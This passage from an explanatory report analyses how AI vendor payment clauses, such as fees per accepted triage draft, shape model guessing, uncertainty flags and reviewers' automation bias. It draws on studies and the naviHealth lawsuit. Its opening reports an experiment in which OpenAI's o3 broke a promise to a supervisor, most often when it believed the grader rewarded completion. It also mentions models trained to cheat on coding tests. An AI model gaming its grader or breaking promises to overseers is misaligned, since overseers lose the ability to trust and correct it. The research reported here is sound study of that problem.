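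The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy got the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task by breaking the promise.

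They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The documents about completion made little difference, because it had broken the promise about as often before it was given any documents. The documents about honesty made it keep the promise, even though they also described leadership as wanting the task finished.

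A second experiment makes it less likely that the late version was just better at absorbing documents. In this experiment, the documents linked the grader, users, leadership and European law to conflicting coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during training when it was set against any of the other three, but results changed much less when those three were set against one another. Training a model to cheat on coding tests also increased the grader's influence. In one model that the research group Redwood Research had trained this way, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

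The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, with software as the grader. But a vendor that scored its triage model by how often nurses accepted its proposals would be making the nurses the graders. A reward-seeking model might then answer accurately on cases it recognised as a test, but go back to proposing what nurses accept when it drafted triage levels for real patients.

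### When reviewers are good teachers

Reviewers are often right, so a model that learns from them can also become more accurate. The catch rate d and the rate of mistaken changes f, from the arithmetic of overrides, show when to expect this. If a draft has a chance p of being right, the chance that reviewers accept it is:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + p(d − f)

With d at 80% and f at 2%, reviewers would accept diagnosis A 74.6% of the time and diagnosis B 43.4% of the time, so the vendor would earn more by proposing A, the more likely diagnosis. The vendor has this incentive whenever d is greater than f and both are the same for every draft, because the draft most likely to be accepted is then also the most likely to be right.

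It can fail when d and f vary in ways the model can predict. The doctor who leaned towards B was too quick to accept B and too slow to accept the other diagnosis, so the model could gain more by following her leaning than by following the evidence. A persuasive explanation can have the same effect if it lowers d for wrong drafts.

Reviewers therefore teach a system better when they can check its answers themselves. A programmer who rejects one of Cursor's suggestions usually knows what they meant to write. In the corrected experiment with the stories, the judge could compare each argument with the text. Reviewers who mostly defer to the system teach it very little, because their acceptances largely repeat its own drafts.

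A triage nurse's decisions are good training data in some cases and poor in others. If she moves a patient up the queue because he is grey and sweating, the vendor learns something from her change that the vital signs may not have shown. But if she forgets the pulse oximeter's bias on darker skin, she will accept drafts that rely on its false readings, and a model trained on her acceptances will learn to keep producing such drafts.

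## What the payment formula does to admissions of uncertainty

When a triage system is likely to be wrong about a patient, the vendor can have it leave the form blank and refer the patient to the nurse, or show its draft with an uncertainty flag, such as a confidence score or a warning. Either can help the hospital, but the effect on the vendor's fee depends on three numbers in the contract.

### When it pays to answer

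Let the vendor earn b for each accepted draft, lose c for each override and earn k for each referral. If a is the chance that the nurse accepts a draft, showing it earns the vendor ab − (1 − a)c on average, while a referral earns k. Showing the draft is worth more when ab − (1 − a)c > k. Adding c to both sides and dividing by b + c gives:

a > (k + c)/(b + c)

| Contract | b | c | k | Lowest chance of acceptance at which answering pays |
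|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for accepted drafts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Adds a penalty for overrides | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Hospital's original clause | $10 | $10 | $10 | 100% |
| Hospital's clause with no pay for blank forms | $10 | $10 | $0 | 50% |

Under the first contract, the vendor earns the most by having the system answer every time, because even a very poor draft might be accepted and a rejected one costs the vendor nothing. Intercom has the same incentive with Fin, since it earns nothing from ordinary handoffs. The formula also gives the earlier results for the hospital's two clauses and, with b at 0.75 and c at 0.25, Cursor's 25% threshold.

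The 75% in the second row is a draft's chance of being accepted rather than of being right, so how strict it is depends on how many wrong drafts the nurses catch. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong drafts and change 2% of correct ones. A draft then has a 75% chance of acceptance when it is about 71% likely to be right. If they catch only 40% of wrong drafts, the draft needs to be only about 39% likely to be right. If they catch 20%, they accept 80% of wrong drafts, so the vendor profits from showing a draft that is certain to be wrong. A buyer who wants a cautious system therefore can't choose c without knowing how carefully its reviewers check.

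### Why a bare override rate leads to too many referrals

Blank forms lower the override rate, as they did for the patients with vague complaints, because the rate's denominator excludes referrals. If a contract pays on that rate alone, the vendor gains by withholding any draft with a below-average chance of acceptance, even one that nurses would probably accept.

A vendor can keep raising its acceptance rate by drafting for fewer patients. Suppose a system drafts levels for four equally large groups of patients, and nurses accept 98%, 95%, 90% and 77% of the drafts for each group. The overall acceptance rate is 90%. If the vendor stops drafting for the 77% group, the rate rises to 94.3%. The 90% group is now below average, so dropping it raises the rate again, to 96.5%. Dropping the 95% group leaves an acceptance rate of 98% and an override rate of only 2%, but the system then drafts for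 just a quarter of the patients.

A contract that pays only for acceptances thus produces too many answers, while one that pays only on the override rate produces too few.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers were rewarding language models for guessing long before any hospital could. They compare models on standard sets of questions called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". In the formula, b is 1 and both c and k are 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but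 its rules might still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contained a falsehood.

They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Solving the threshold formula for c, with b = 1 and k = 0, gives the same penalty. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested this on four leading 2025 models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using 4,326 factual questions and stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

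To reduce errors, the researchers also had each model answer every question twice and decline if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. A vendor paid only for acceptances would have the same reason as that developer to reject the method.

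This is good evidence that common grading favours guessing, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data, so a model that has learned to produce birthdays will get some of them wrong.

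### How much leading models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many topics. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models don't necessarily guess less.

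The test's overall score, described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones by the same amount and ignores refusals, so in the formula b and c are both 1 and k is 0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and declined the rest. Shares like these can be used to estimate what three of the models would earn per 100 questions under other payment rules. In the first three payment columns, the reviewer accepts every right answer and overrides every wrong one. In the last, the reviewer overrides only a fifth of the wrong ones.

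| Model | Right | Wrong | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 3, reviewer catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 48 |

With no penalty, the model that guesses most earns the most. With a penalty of 3, it earns far less than the other two, unless the reviewer misses most errors. In that case it earns the most again, and slightly more than it did with no penalty and a perfect reviewer, because the reviewer accepts 14 of its 17 wrong answers.

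These are factual questions, not triage decisions, and a vendor building on one of these models can change how often it declines to answer. The models also ran at different effort settings. Still, the comparison suggests that guessing is partly a design choice. In every hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got ten more right than Gemini 4 Argon and about two or three more wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 got about seven more right than Carbon and about thirteen more wrong. Which of these trades is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the payment formula may give that harm a quite different weight than the patient would.

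### What a warning costs the vendor

A referral removes the draft, while a flag leaves it in place and gives the nurse a reason to check it. A hospital would often want a flag for a doubtful case, since the nurse gets both the system's suggestion and a warning about it. But a flag that makes nurses check drafts more carefully will usually make them accept those drafts less often.

Suppose a flag lowers the chance that nurses accept a certain draft from 90% to 70%. Without the flag, the vendor earns 0.9b − 0.1c on average. With it, the vendor earns 0.7b − 0.3c, so the flag costs the vendor 0.2(b + c).

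| What the vendor does | Average pay, b = 1 and c = 0 | Average pay, b = 1 and c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the draft without a flag | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shows the draft with a flag | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Refers the case | 0 | 0 |

Raising c from 0 to 3 makes the vendor refer cases with less than a 75% chance of acceptance, but it also raises the cost of the flag from 0.2 to 0.8. A heavier override penalty therefore encourages referrals and discourages flags. If the hospital insisted on a flag for this draft, the vendor in the last column would rather refer the case, and the nurse would lose a suggestion she would have accepted 70% of the time.

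The vendor loses the same amount whether the flag is useful or not. In a hypothetical set of 100 such drafts, 70 are right. Without a flag, nurses accept all the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. With a very good flag, they accept 68 right ones and 2 wrong ones. Missed errors fall from 20 to 2, but the nurses also wrongly change 2 right drafts. With a useless flag that only makes nurses nervous, they might accept 50 right drafts and the same 20 wrong ones. Both flags reduce acceptances from 90 to 70, so either would cost the vendor $400 under the hospital's clause.

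The buyer can reduce this cost without losing the 75% threshold. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of 3 for errors gives a test-taker the same incentives as a credit of 0.75 for declining. In the contract, that means setting b at 1, c at 0 and k at 0.75. The flag then costs the vendor 0.2 instead of 0.8. The vendor still gains by hiding it, but the gain is smaller, which matters if the vendor cares about its reputation. However, the hospital now pays for cases in which the nurse does all the work. The vendor also gains less from improving its drafts, because it earns b + c by turning an override into an acceptance, whether by correcting the draft or by removing the warning.

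If the system flags one draft in five, nurses may also reasonably trust the other four more, which could make up for the vendor's loss on the flagged one. In the example, acceptance of the unflagged drafts would have to rise by five percentage points to do that. This seems possible when nurses start out suspicious of the system, but much less likely when they already accept nearly everything.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

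Experiments confirm that a well-placed warning can lead people to accept far fewer wrong outputs. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI partner picks one and places it on a board that the person can't see. When participants saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones.

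The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to the messages about wrong moves. Participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the correct ones. A buyer would want this result, but a vendor with b at 1 and c at 3 would see its expected payment fall by about 1.7 per wrong move, because the chance of acceptance fell by 42 percentage points.

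The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could place warnings more accurately than any real system could. When they placed the same warnings according to the AI's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people followed the warnings but did not make better decisions. A vendor could therefore have a legitimate reason to leave out a warning. Participants also only said how they would respond, so the results may differ in live work.

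Other kinds of flag can raise acceptance. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one of three displays:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
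|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the highlighted words changed agreement significantly, and they increased it. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. The scores for each reasoning step led people to check less. The chance that a participant clicked on the answer's links fell from 56% to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt able to judge the answer from the display alone.

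A contract that only requires the vendor to "show uncertainty" would allow any of these. If highlighted words had the same effect on nurses, the hospital's vendor could use them to meet the requirement and earn an extra $1.12 per draft, while the nurses' decisions got no better. But nurses know far more about triage than these participants knew about medicine, so they may use the highlighting better.

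An AI's wording also affects how much people rely on it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, an AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". According to Poelitz and colleagues, the phrases reduced acceptance without making people more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that they reduced over-reliance on wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues add that an impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but", worked less well. The accounts differ on how much the warning helped users, but in all of them people relied less on the AI, which would cost a vendor money.

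### Whether vendors hide uncertainty to protect their fees

None of these experiments involved a vendor whose pay depended on acceptance. They show that some warnings would cost such a vendor money, but not that any vendor has removed a warning for that reason. Direct evidence would be something like a vendor's internal messages, or a comparison of the same product sold to some buyers for a flat fee and to others under an acceptance clause. Without such evidence, the claim that override charges suppress warnings is a prediction based on how the payment is calculated.

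Models often give few warnings anyway, so a product with few warnings is not evidence of suppression. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%, although the instructions were often ambiguous. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, asked too many questions when asking let it avoid a penalty.

Training on human approval may be one reason for the lack of warnings. Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' argument that such training can make models overconfident by penalising expressions of uncertainty. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, an older model, before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that models can lose this calibration in later training. An acceptance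 clause would give the vendor a financial reason not to fix this.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts that rewards accurate statements of uncertainty. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If a triage system states a probability q that its draft is right, its Brier score is (1 − q)² when the draft is right and q² when it is wrong.

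If a draft has a 70% chance of being right and the system reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 95% improves the score when the draft is right but makes it much worse when the draft is wrong, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27. Understating the chance also worsens the expected score, which is 0.25 if the system reports 50%.

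If the true chance is p and the vendor's system states q, the expected score (lower is better) is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The vendor can't change the first term by misstating the probability, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score, as they do here.

If the hospital replaced its override charge with a deduction of $20 times the Brier score, honestly reporting 70% would cost the vendor $4.20 on average, and claiming 95% would cost $5.45. Under the override charge, claiming 95% would save the vendor $4 if it raised acceptance from 70% to 90%.

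The Brier score also rewards a system for telling easy cases from hard ones. Suppose half of the drafts are certain to be right and the other half have an 80% chance of being right. A system that states 90% every time is calibrated, because 90% of its drafts are right, but the nurse can't tell from this which drafts to check. Its expected score is 0.09. If it states 100% for the easy half and 80% for the rest, the score improves to 0.08.

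But a Brier deduction doesn't determine what to pay for referrals, so the hospital still has to choose k. If a blank form costs the vendor nothing, the vendor will prefer to withhold the draft, because an honest claim of 50% still costs it $5.

The hospital also has to find out which drafts were right, and it can't infer this from whether the nurse accepted them. Suppose nurses trust the labels completely, accepting 95% of drafts labelled 95% and 70% of drafts labelled 70%. If the hospital scores the labels against acceptance, both look perfectly calibrated, but the expected score is 0.05 for the first label and 0.21 for the second, where lower is better. The vendor would therefore do better to label every draft 95%, even those with a 70% chance of being right. The score rewards honesty only if the person who decides the right level hasn't seen the label.

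## Pressure on the human reviewers

The payment clause in the hospital's contract can affect the triage nurse, even though she didn't sign the contract and earns the same salary whatever she does with a draft. The vendor designs the screen she works on, and the hospital manages her time. Each override costs the vendor $20 and saves the hospital $20, so the vendor has a reason to discourage overrides and the hospital has a reason to encourage them.

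### How a clause reaches the nurse

The easiest way for the vendor to reduce overrides is through the layout of the screen. It can make "accept" a large button that responds to the Enter key and hide "change" in a menu. It can require a written reason only for changes, as the EDIT triage tool does. It can also have the software record a draft as accepted if the nurse hasn't touched it within two minutes.

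Other kinds of pressure need the hospital's cooperation. The vendor might supply a dashboard that ranks nurses by override rate, and the contract might require the hospital to retrain those with the highest rates or to keep each assessment under three minutes. Such pressure can have a legitimate purpose. Written reasons for overrides help the vendor find errors, some nurses need training, and sick people shouldn't have to wait. But a high override rate can reflect either stubbornness or care. A nurse who catches 80% of wrong drafts will rank above a colleague who catches 40%, so the hospital may retrain the better reviewer.

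Small obstacles can matter even to a nurse who knows exactly how good the drafts are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Working it out costs her λ in effort. If the AI has a chance P_AI of being right and she has a chance P_H, accepting earns her P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β, while working it out earns P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. She therefore does best by accepting whenever:

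P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the nurse would spend up to 20 minutes to turn a wrong level into a right one, so γ + β is 20. Her own assessment takes 2 extra minutes and is right 90% of the time. She then does best to accept any draft with at least an 80% chance of being right, even if her own assessment would be more likely to be right. Now suppose the vendor adds a form that takes 3 minutes to fill in after each override. If she expects to override a third of the drafts she checks, λ rises from 2 to 3 minutes and the threshold drops to 75%. The patient, who spends none of this time, would presumably value a right level at much more than 20 minutes.

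Raising the stakes for the reviewer has the opposite effect, because λ then matters less. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports a similar view from Thomas Dratsch, who studies radiologists' use of AI. He thinks people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. A dashboard of override rates instead makes nurses accountable for how often they agree with the system.

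### When the buyer gains from an override

If the hospital's nurses changed another 500 correct drafts a month, the hospital would save $10,000. This would be a bad way to save money in triage, because some patients would end up at the wrong level. But in many jobs a buyer can reject an output and still use it. If the contract pays only for accepted drafts, an employee can read an AI's draft letter, click "reject" and type the same letter, and the buyer gets it without paying.

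Under Intercom's rules, an employee's reply doesn't cancel the charge for a resolved conversation. If it did, a shop could avoid paying by having someone add "Have a nice day!" to every conversation that Fin had resolved.

Outright cheating is probably rare, because the vendor can compare rejected drafts with the final versions and the employee who does the extra typing doesn't get the savings. A less obvious problem is that the buyer has less reason to prevent unnecessary overrides. A hospital might change its triage guideline and be slow to tell the vendor, or a manager might advise nurses to change the triage level whenever they are in doubt. The vendor would find it hard to prove bad faith in either case.

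Some reviewers override too often even when they have no financial reason to. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after they are told it is more accurate. This tendency appears in roughly 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

A vendor paid by how often humans override its system has a fair reason to ask for reports on individual nurses and written explanations of their overrides, since it needs some protection against careless or self-interested ones. But these measures also discourage justified overrides, and reviewers often accept wrong answers even without such pressure.

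### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

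| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The size of the effect is harder to apply to a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the experiment measured responses to a purported AI, not to a product in use. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, and the experiment compared reading with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been harder to read.

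A smaller study from July 2026 used a commercial product and also tested readers without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

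But when the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% without the AI. Chen's team concluded that vendors should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

An override charge could push a vendor to show fewer marks. The vendor loses money when a reader dismisses a false alarm, because that counts as an override, but not when the AI marks nothing and the reader finds nothing. The study had only 10 readers, too few to estimate precisely how many cancers would be missed as a result, but missing marks were clearly more dangerous than false alarms for these readers.

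### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

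Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 23 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gap might have been larger if everyone had read the advice.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from the scores how many doctors in the second group, if any, gave up a correct diagnosis because of automation bias. Some may never have had the right diagnosis and only missed out on the good advice that the first group received.

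In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, so they could separate helpful changes from harmful ones. The 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

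In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. If the sources themselves persuaded doctors, a vendor paid for acceptance would profit from citations that merely look relevant. But removing citations wouldn't be a good remedy. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought the sources supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

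Doctors can also agree with a wrong AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The matches they made without seeing it were presumably due to hard cases that misled both the doctors and the AI.

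The difference of 17 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, so this study is weak evidence of automation bias. It is more useful for showing that most of the matching errors might have happened anyway. The assistant also helped overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and with its help they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

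### Paying reviewers to think

If reviewers accept too many AI outputs because checking takes effort, a buyer could pay them to check. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or identify the picture themselves.

One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group, with a "static" bonus, earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had chosen to solve the picture. A third group had a "dynamic" bonus, which paid 6 pence on top of the basic 3, but only for pictures where the AI's confidence was low. People in every group could earn at most £1.80.

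| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers per person, roughly | 16 | 17 | 15 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but participants gamed the static one. Many chose to "solve" a picture and then gave the AI's answer. Some of them must have reached that answer themselves, since people who look carefully will often agree with a correct AI. But participants also wrote that they had chosen to solve pictures just to collect the bonus. At a hospital, a bonus for independent assessments could likewise lead reviewers to submit many of the AI's answers as their own.

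On pictures that people tend to get right more often than the AI, where the dynamic bonus was meant to help, accuracy was 57.3% with it and 49.9% without a bonus. But participants with the dynamic bonus finished fewer pictures, partly because the task was more mentally demanding, and they gave fewer correct answers in total. The bonus would therefore be a poor choice for a clinic with a crowded waiting room, but a good one where mistakes have very serious consequences.

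The overall differences in accuracy are only about one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant after giving more weight to participants with more reliable results, but groups of 60 people would be too small for an ordinary comparison to detect such an effect. The change in how people used the AI is much better established than the change in accuracy.

Paying reviewers for accuracy avoids rewarding the appearance of effort, but it may not make them much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually correct. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, unassisted workers were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate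 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers who had help from the AI fact-checker also did no better with a bonus.

In one promising result, the bonus raised unassisted workers' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. But workers who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted workers, with or without the bonus. The 80% target may have seemed out of reach to people who averaged 67%. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which higher pay did reduce over-reliance, so the question isn't settled.

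Changing the display worked better than changing the pay. When the fact-checker showed only its search results and selected quotations, without a verdict, workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and didn't fall on those it had judged wrongly. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the workers had more practice. By then, showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

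A vendor paid for acceptance would have trouble earning anything from the evidence-only display, since it contains no verdict for the reviewer to accept.

### naviHealth and the 1% target

The best-known case of a company pressing its staff to follow an algorithm is that of naviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, though it involves no vendor clause. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth has used it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans.

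In 2023 the health-news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the 1% target risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critic's account that draws on STAT's reporting about internal documents.

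For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about 5 hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff couldn't allow even one extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average across many patients, they could allow one patient an extra day but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. In both cases the target measured agreement with the algorithm, not whether patients could safely go home.

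UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict is only a guide. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports Optum's position that the tool supports care and doesn't decide claims, and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. Both this and STAT's account could be true, because a physician may make every final decision while the company judges other employees by how closely stays match the prediction. Medicare's WISeR programme also relies on clinicians to sign off on denials, but a signature doesn't show how free the clinician was to decide otherwise.

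Relatives of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgment and cut off care too early. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The 90% error rate that news reports often cite for nH Predict is an allegation from the lawsuit, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Those 18 reversals are a bad sign, but people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can't use the reversals to estimate how many of the other 9,980 decisions were wrong.

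In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee separately reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much the algorithm, the staff targets and other policy changes each contributed to the rise.

The courts haven't yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025, a judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He dismissed other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

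On 9 March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating as far back as January 2017, including performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who handled these claims. ArentFox Schiff reports that the judge wanted the older records partly to see how employees' incentives changed after the tool was introduced. The records could show whether disagreeing with nH Predict cost staff money, but the public won't have access to them.

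In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that expert reports and the request to represent a whole class of patients were still to come. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, and Cigna is fighting one over a different system, PxDx.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

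The UnitedHealth suit concerns what an insurer promised its customers. A doctor who disagrees with an AI worries about how a jury would see their own decision if the patient came to harm.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants judged the same mistake more harshly when an AI had found what the radiologist missed. For the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

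In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave the doctor no similar advantage.

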